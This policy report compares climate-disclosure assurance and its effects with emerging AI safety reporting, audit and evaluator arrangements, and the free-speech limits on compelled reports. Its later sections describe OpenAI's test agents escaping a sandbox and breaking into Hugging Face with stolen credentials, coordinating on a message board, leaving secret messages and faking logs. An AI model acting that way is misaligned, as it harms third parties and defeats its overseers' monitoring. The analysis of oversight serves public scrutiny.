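
### What California and the EU require, and who pays

After the waiver for the first reports, SB 253 requires limited assurance for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, rising to reasonable assurance in 2030. The verifier must be independent and have significant experience with greenhouse gas emissions, but does not have to be an accountant. The company must give the state the complete assurance report.

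California plans a stricter check of a few figures, while the EU has settled for a lighter check of a much longer report. The CSRD would originally have later raised the requirement from limited to reasonable assurance, but the 2026 amendments removed that step. They also gave the Commission until July 2027 to adopt a common standard for limited assurance. A company's financial auditor can do the work, and national governments can also allow other auditors and accredited verification firms to do it.

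In both places the company chooses and pays its verifier. A verifier that finds too many errors may lose the contract, so it has a reason to be lenient.

The clearest evidence of how much auditors' incentives matter comes from factory pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and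 the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. A company reporting under SB 253 also has less to gain from a false figure than a factory in Gujarat did, because the act sets no limit on emissions. And a large accounting firm might lose more from a scandal than from displeasing one client. Still, neither California nor the EU has adopted random assignment or central payment, the changes that most directly address the conflict of interest.

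### Whether a company followed its framework, and whether the framework is any good

An auditor can check whether an AI developer followed its framework. The auditor can also judge whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low, since a developer could fully comply with an inadequate framework.

In the earlier example of the EU code, a company had to add a filter because novices using its model scored 44 per cent on a set of laboratory planning tasks. To check compliance, an auditor needs the test records, the settings of each product and time with the staff responsible. The auditor can then confirm that the score was 44 per cent and that the filter was on.

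To judge adequacy, the auditor must assess whether planning laboratory tasks on paper is good evidence of the ability to make a weapon, whether the testers tried hard enough, and whether the filter works. For that it needs access to the model, including a version without safeguards, and enough computing power to run its own tests. It may also need to see how the company trained the model. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote in October 2026 that independent experiments would ideally need the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

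An emissions verifier mostly checks compliance, because the GHG Protocol already defines how to count a tonne and the reporting laws do not require the verifier to judge whether a company's emissions are acceptable. The verifier still has to use some judgement, for example about whether an industry average is a fair estimate for a particular dairy farm. But unlike the supermarket, which did not write the accounting rules, an AI developer writes both its framework and the report on how well it followed that framework.

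Accountants have a partial answer to this problem. Under international assurance standards, they should accept a job only if the criteria are suitable, which includes being clear enough for different auditors to reach similar conclusions. A promise to "apply safeguards as appropriate" would probably fail that test. Requiring audits could therefore push developers towards precise wording, despite the legal incentive to be vague. Much would depend on whether auditors were willing to turn down clients whose wording was too vague.

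### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York law have no equivalent (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with one section of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and the ban on false statements. That section also requires the developer to follow its framework, so the auditor should look for broken promises such as the missing filter in the earlier example. The deadlines for reporting incidents are in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer met them.

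The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. Those limits make sense for details of how to defeat a biological weapons filter, but they would make it hard to work through thousands of pages of test results.

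The auditor's report has to include:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and advice on how to improve
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules
- the names of the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
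- the lead auditor's signature.

Only the developer is sure to receive the full report. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The act gives these two offices only the redacted version, even on request, although the National Law Review (2026) says they receive the full reports. The act does exempt any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

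Redactions could weaken enforcement. If the auditor found the missing filter, the developer might black out the product's name, arguing that it would help attackers. The developer has to describe and justify its redactions, so the Attorney General would probably know that something had gone wrong, but would have to investigate to learn which product was involved. California's climate law gives the state the complete assurance report, though that report contains far fewer secrets than an AI audit.

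SB 315 addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year. Because so few companies qualify as large developers, losing one client could badly hurt a specialist audit firm. The Gujarat results are therefore a reason for Illinois to consider assigning auditors itself. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would also require independent audits.

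### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires developers to have audits, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. Developers can still check their own work under SB 53, even though Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the new laws, told CBS News that the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework".

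Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the Attorney General.

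A registered auditor cannot take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also cannot seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the rule would have barred it from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final rule has no waiting period. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules under certain conditions, because they already answer to the state's Board of Accountancy.

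The other law, SB 813, creates official recognition for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organization can charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but its fee cannot depend on the findings. It must also reach its conclusions free from the company's control. Each recognized organization will report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

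Companies have a modest legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, a court can consider an audit done to a recognized standard, though the audit doesn't decide the case. An early draft of the bill offered a much stronger incentive by presuming that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time of the injury, leaving the injured person to prove otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Many more developers would probably have sought certification, but a lenient certifier could then have shielded a careless developer from liability.

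Another draft, analyzed for the California Assembly, dealt separately with compliance and adequacy. An audit could check whether a model complied with state law or assess it against an "advanced safety standard". Amendments on 24 August removed both the standards and the commission that would have written them. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the change and argued that companies' own impact assessments and risk programs can promote responsible AI without the concerns that outside audits raise. Those programs may well improve safety, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's own account of the results.

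The final law defines an audit as a check of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Recognized organizations must also be able to assess risk itself, and a developer could hire one to do that, but California will not provide a safety standard for that assessment.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The deepest outside checks so far are voluntary. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". They would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

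Anthropic had started giving independent evaluators internal access by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people from METR have company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, sets out its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

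| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves staff in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
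| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture and a few other categories | Information it considers a security risk, intellectual property or technically infeasible to share |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can redact narrow categories | Apollo will publish reports and can explain the limits on its work |

METR can also say publicly that Anthropic has redacted too much, without revealing what was redacted, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But SecureBio, which does narrower reviews of biological risks for Anthropic, needs the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

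In a six-week pilot, Transluce will test adequacy directly by examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). An auditor checking only compliance could confirm that OpenAI had run all of those tests and not notice if they missed most deception.

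OpenAI's program falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Conversations with staff matter because an outsider may not know which documents to ask for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organizations over time. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the program and the choice of partners but agrees that the program does not meet the pledge.

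Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, has too few staff, and is too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR's freedom to publish without approval answers part of the criticism, but does not give it a legal right to stay. The Illinois auditor is in almost the reverse position, with a right to see documents but no duty to judge whether the framework is good enough.

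Investigators need enough time as well as access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated, spending six days at OpenAI in all. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

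A fuel auditor can avoid this problem by taking a sample, because ordinary recording errors tend to show up in a few dozen invoices. Dangerous behavior by a model may be much rarer. If a model evades its controls in one of every 10,000 sessions, an auditor who reads 300 sessions at random has only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it even once. A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 30,000 sessions, which in practice means relying on AI to do most of the reading.

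## Whether reporting duties change what companies do

A company can publish an accurate report and pay an auditor to check it without changing what it does. Researchers have tested how much mandatory climate reporting changes companies' behavior by comparing companies that had to report with similar ones that did not. The AI laws are too recent for such studies, but in 2026 AI agents broke into several organizations' computer systems, and how those break-ins became public is an early test of what the laws cause to be disclosed.

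### What companies report voluntarily

Declaring support for the TCFD does not seem to have made companies report more. Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke examined supporters' reports with ClimateBERT, a language model trained on texts about climate change. According to *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a research survey, they found little disclosure about strategy or about metrics and targets, the two pillars that take the most work. *Fine-tuning ClimateBert transformer with ClimaText for the disclosure analysis* (2023) explains that the companies mostly described immaterial risks. The four researchers called this "cheap talk" and "cherry-picking".

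The same team then studied a much larger sample, 14,584 annual reports from large listed companies for 2010 to 2020. *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022) measured how specific the climate claims in these reports were. On a measure like this, "we are committed to a greener future" is cheap talk, while "we will replace 400 diesel lorries by 2028" is not. Voluntary reporting schemes did little to prevent cheap talk, but there was less of it where investors had joined campaigns that press individual companies about their climate plans.

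Companies with more cheap talk also had faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage, according to a summary in *Discourse vs emissions* (2025). Companies may write vaguely because their emissions are growing and their press is bad, so the correlation does not show that vague reports cause emissions. The result about investors is more useful for AI. Shareholders who asked for details seem to have had some success, while a template alone achieved little.

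### Emissions under mandatory reporting

Britain's 2013 emissions rule is a better test, because researchers can measure its effect without relying on the companies' own reports. Under the EU's emissions trading system, large power stations, steel mills and other plants were already filing verified emissions figures in a public register. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues added up these figures by owner for about ten years around 2013 and compared British listed companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe, which the rule did not cover.

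This kind of comparison removes changes that affected both groups. If the British companies had cut their emissions by 15 per cent and the others by 7, the researchers would attribute the 8-point difference to the rule. Their actual estimate was about 8 per cent. Emissions also fell by about 10 per cent relative to sales, so the companies were not simply producing less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

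An effect of that size is surprising because the rule made so little new information public. Anyone could already look up the plants in the register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies were taking part in a voluntary disclosure scheme. The main change was that each company had to print one total in its annual report. The researchers suggest that this worked as public shaming, by making it easier for outsiders to see which companies polluted most.

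The figure of 8 per cent is probably only a rough guide. Earlier versions of the study put the cut at 14 to 18 per cent, with production costs about 9 per cent higher. British power producers also had to pay an extra charge on their emissions during those years, which gave them a separate reason to cut. But a study by Grewal (2021) also suggests that mandatory reporting reduced emissions. Among companies that had already been reporting voluntarily, the British ones went on to report larger cuts than the others, especially if they had started with high emissions, though the companies supplied these figures themselves.

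The United States has required large industrial facilities to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency since 2010, and the agency publishes the figures for each facility. Tomar studied this program and found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after publication began. Tomar had to estimate what the facilities emitted before they began reporting, so the starting point is less certain than in the British study.

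Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied American power plants under the same program. Plants that had to report cut their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 per cent, and the effect was stronger at plants owned by listed companies. But companies that owned both kinds of plant shifted some of their emissions to the plants that did not have to report.

A reporting rule can look more effective than it is if companies shift emissions to plants that don't have to report. Suppose a company owns two plants that each emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and only one has to report. If the company moves production that emits 5,000 tonnes from the reporting plant to the other, the reporting plant will emit 95,000 tonnes and the other 105,000. A researcher who compared the two would find a gap of 10,000 tonnes, although the company's total had not changed.

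The British study would miss some shifts too. It covers plants that British companies owned elsewhere in Europe, but not plants outside the trading system. A company could also have lowered its own emissions by buying steel from a supplier instead of making it.

A reporting rule for mines is a closer comparison to AI safety. A 2010 American law made mining companies report accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, and Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that worker safety in their mines improved. Like the British emissions rule, the mining rule required only reporting. However, mining accidents happen often enough for researchers to count them, unlike AI catastrophes.

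It is too early to expect similar results for the CSRD or IFRS S2. The British researchers used several years of data from before and after the rule, while the first CSRD reports appeared only in 2025. The EU's decision to exempt most companies may eventually help, because researchers can compare companies just above the new size limits with those just below.

The existing studies suggest that mandatory reporting reduced emissions modestly, probably by less than 10 per cent. Every company measures emissions in the same unit, so the effect could well be smaller when companies have to report on something vaguer.

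### Whether the same pressures exist in AI

Climate policy relies most on investors to change what companies do. *Carbon disclosure, greenhouse gas emissions and market value of FTSE 350 firms* (2024) found that the 2013 rule raised the market value of large British companies that had already disclosed voluntarily and lowered that of companies that had not. An AI developer's investors have less reason to react to safety reports, because if its model helped someone cause a disaster, most of the harm would fall on other people and the developer might not have to pay for it.

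Companies also learn from one another's reports. Tomar's results suggest that this was an important reason for the American emission cuts. A manager who discovers that a rival's cement plant emits 20 per cent less per tonne knows that improvement is possible. AI developers cannot compare themselves in this way without common measures, but they can learn from each other's accidents. Anthropic might have discovered the three break-ins by its own models much later if OpenAI had not announced the Hugging Face attack first.

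Public pressure on AI companies is already intense. Within four months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had received letters and subpoenas from state officials and faced a lawsuit over it. But this pressure depends on the public finding out about incidents, and incident reports made to a state office under SB 53 stay confidential.

Some managers may act only because a reporting duty makes them measure a problem for the first time. That cannot explain the British result, because the plants were already measuring their emissions. This effect could matter a great deal in AI, but a badly written rule can discourage measurement instead. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that companies have a reason to do fewer risk assessments, or do them badly, if they must report only what the assessments find and no rule sets how thorough they must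 be. This objection partly applies to SB 53, which lets developers choose, in their own frameworks, how to assess risks from internal use.

Even if reporting makes AI safer, researchers will struggle to detect the effect. Only a handful of companies have the heaviest duties, so there are few to compare, and the worst harms may never happen, whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory. Smaller failures are more common, and OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If reporting had the same effect on such failures as it had on British emissions, 80 cases would fall to about 74. But if the cases were independent of one another, chance alone would typically change the count by about a dozen from one period to the next.

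### The proposal to use securities law

One way to strengthen the investor channel is to treat AI failures as financial news. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, do this through the forms that listed companies already file. The proposal is modelled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule. That rule requires companies to report a material cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days, and to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk.

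Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add a similar 8-K item for AI incidents and a standing section on AI in annual reports. A company would report an incident if it had a meaningful effect on the business, for example if a model mispriced loans, or a service failed because the company lost access to another developer's model. They prefer this test to thresholds based on a model's abilities because courts and investors already understand it.

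One study examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 to show what investors are missing. About two-thirds of the filings were positive in tone, and safety was rarely mentioned. Most of the news was commercial, such as partnerships and computing contracts. Annual reports were not much better. In 2024, 56 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, named AI as a risk, but often in standard phrases that would fit almost any company.

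Strauss and colleagues think the cybersecurity rule has worked, partly because the SEC also prosecuted offenders. Companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable form, and seem to spend more on security. Their evidence is much weaker than that in the British emissions studies, because they do not compare companies under the rule with a group outside it.

The bigger problem is that the test would leave out a serious danger to the public if it was unlikely to cost the developer anything. American courts weigh how likely an event is against how large it would be, so even a 1 per cent chance of the company losing $20 billion might be material. But the direct cost to OpenAI of breaking into Hugging Face was probably small for a company of its size. Investors would still have cared about the lawsuits and delays that followed, but OpenAI would have had to predict those within days.

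The proposal would also not cover private companies. Before the JOBS Act of 2012, a company had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders. The act raised that threshold to 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or income. An investment vehicle that pools money from 300 people can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each investor in the vehicle, and would also require a company to register once it had raised perhaps $1 billion privately.

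OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the AI items were proposed. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so the rules on annual reports and material events now apply to it without any change to the JOBS Act. Its prospectus has already revealed an important safety fact, that the company had met its own threshold for AI research. A listing would give OpenAI the same duties. But unless the SEC adopts the AI items, both companies would mostly decide for themselves which AI failures investors need to hear about.

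### The first year of SB 53

It is easier to see what companies have published under SB 53 than whether they comply with it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI published safety frameworks or reports on new models in 2026. But at a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

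Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) anticipated this, since SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance.

The first prominent complaint came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the act took effect, OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as having High capability in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group argued that even if the framework's rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

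Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. A court case would show whether the state can enforce an ambiguous promise, and if it cannot, developers will have another reason to make their promises vague.

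Independent assessments suggest that SB 53 has not stopped companies from weakening their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The act allows such changes if companies publish them and explain their reasons.

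The duty to report incidents looked like a clearer improvement. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information about any process at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents. In its framework, the company said only that it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. SB 53 instead set a deadline for reporting, but only for the incidents it defines.

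### How the break-ins of 2026 became public

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. The sandbox's only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages from public sites. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in this service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials and other methods.

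About 1,200 AI agents running on these models found a message board where they could communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents were responsible. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had carried it out.

Reuters reported that the evidence had been in OpenAI's logs for more than a week, and that Hugging Face had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. Saunders recounts this in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* and notes that OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. California also said in a later complaint that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

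Other cases then came to light.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face announced the attack; OpenAI took responsibility five days later |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models entered other organizations' systems during tests | The companies disclosed it soon after OpenAI's announcement |
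| OpenAI's agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau | OpenAI disclosed it in September, after reviewing its models' activity |

AI companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised in it to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The promise is broader than anything in SB 53, but OpenAI decides how to apply it.

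The most detailed account of the Hugging Face attack also depended on OpenAI's consent. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded, so their report explained the agents' behavior much better than OpenAI's.

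### Whether state law required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws share California's definition, so they would not have required a report either if they had been in force.

Arnold and Llerena explain that only the rule on models that deceive their developers could have applied, because the attack injured nobody and caused no catastrophe. That rule excludes evaluations designed to provoke deception and applies only when catastrophic risk is materially higher.

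KQED reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking within a controlled environment, not to see whether the models would deceive the company or attack a third party. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is showing a higher catastrophic risk, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

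In July, they also doubted whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all, because the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's report, published in late August, described agents leaving secret messages for one another and faking parts of their activity logs. The report makes the case for deception considerably stronger than when Snow spoke. It does not settle the question of catastrophic risk, but it shows how hard it is to classify an incident before anyone has investigated it. A developer has to decide whether an event qualifies before the state receives the information it would need to judge.

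Arnold and Llerena would therefore require short reports on a much wider range of events, including any theft of a model or loss of control over one, whether or not it caused harm. They would also give officials the power to ask follow-up questions, since current laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Routine reports could be due later, so that engineers could deal with an emergency first.

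A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI identified itself publicly within five days of the victim's announcement, well inside California's 15-day limit. The delay came earlier, when OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agents were doing, and better monitoring would have helped. A deadline that runs from when a company discovers an incident does not help much if the company isn't looking for incidents.

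In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The change would require developers to monitor models for conduct that could break another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But the request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

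Some observers doubt OpenAI's motives. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit, quoted by The Next Web, argued that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The legal scholar Kate Klonick argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that self-serving hype about the attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Similarly, *Detecting Greenwashing* suggests that some companies report on the climate to improve their image, and cites research in which companies with higher emissions published more about the climate.

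### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State officials soon turned to other laws. On 4 August, attorneys general from several states told OpenAI in a letter that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was secure (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation that month and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

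Bonta sued on 16 November, in the first case a state had brought over the attacks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of failing to follow its own internal policies. The second accusation resembles SB 53's rule that a developer must follow its framework. But the lawsuit's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, come from much older and more general laws. The state can use those laws without showing that the attack was a critical safety incident.

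California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, as well as any profits from the alleged misconduct and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the 80 or so losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would be about $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements, but an order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the penalty.

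OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Other companies' models have done similar things; AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken* names Anthropic, Google and Meta. But the other companies' incidents do not answer the separate charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, and no court has yet ruled on that charge.

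OpenAI told the Attorney General's office about roughly 80 losses of control during testing. These are self-reported failures, not confirmed cyberattacks. The office had begun investigating after an attack that, according to state officials, SB 53 did not require anyone to report. The complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

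## Free speech limits on compelled reports in the United States

California could subpoena OpenAI because it suspected the company of breaking the law. A reporting law also applies to companies under no suspicion, and makes them publish documents they might never have written otherwise. The First Amendment limits what a state can require through such a law. In November 2026, a federal appeals court relied on the amendment to rule against large parts of California's climate reporting laws, and parts of the state's AI law are open to a similar challenge.

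### How courts test a law that compels speech

The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. In 1943, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not make children salute the flag. Companies have this protection too. It covers facts as well as opinions, so a state cannot defend a reporting law just by showing that the reports would be true.

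The protection is weaker for commercial speech, which at its core is speech that only proposes a sale or other transaction, as an advertisement does. In less clear cases, courts consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, also treats contract negotiations and warnings on retail products as commercial speech.

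| Test | When courts generally use it | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels speech that is not commercial | A compelling interest, and no adequate alternative that restricts speech less |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law compels commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* test | The law compels a purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosure | A reasonable link to the state's purpose, and no undue burden |

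The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to disclose those costs. Courts still disagree about when a factual disclosure becomes controversial.

If a state required a paint company to print the amount of lead on each tin, a court would probably apply the *Zauderer* test and probably uphold the requirement. If the state instead required the company to publish its views on whether paint makers owe compensation to poisoned families, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny and probably strike the requirement down.

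Even a product warning can fail the intermediate test. In *Nawg v. Rob Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against California's cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate. It found that California had less burdensome ways to spread its message than requiring sellers to deliver it.

### Why the court allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over SB 253 and SB 261 in January 2024. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* quotes a later motion in which the groups complained that California was "compelling them to speak the State's preferred views on climate change". Judge Otis Wright of the federal district court in Los Angeles refused to block either law. According to Dechert, he considered both laws to be regulations of commercial speech. He applied the *Zauderer* test to SB 253's emissions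 figures and intermediate scrutiny to SB 261's more subjective risk reports.

The Ninth Circuit partly disagreed in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a 2–1 decision written by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen and issued on 9 November 2026. The court was deciding only whether to block the laws while the lawsuit continues, so it ruled on which side was likely to win. The judges estimated that SB 253 affects roughly 1,971 companies and SB 261 roughly 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

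The Chamber argued that the reports were not "closely tethered" to any product or transaction, because they applied to "every product" and appeared outside any advertisement (Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?*). The majority replied that speech can be commercial without proposing a sale. Scope 1 and 2 reports contain standardized facts about a company's own operations that investors, lenders and insurers can use to decide whether to do business with it. The court wrote that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

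It also mattered that a company does not have to take a position. The supermarket chain in the earlier examples has to report how many tonnes its lorries and refrigerators emit, but not whether it considers the total too high or accepts blame for climate change.

The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny and found that California had substantial interests in giving investors information they lack and in reducing emissions. For the second interest, it relied on studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent. It rejected the Chamber's suggestions that California could have covered only listed companies or estimated emissions itself. Because the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny, the court did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied.

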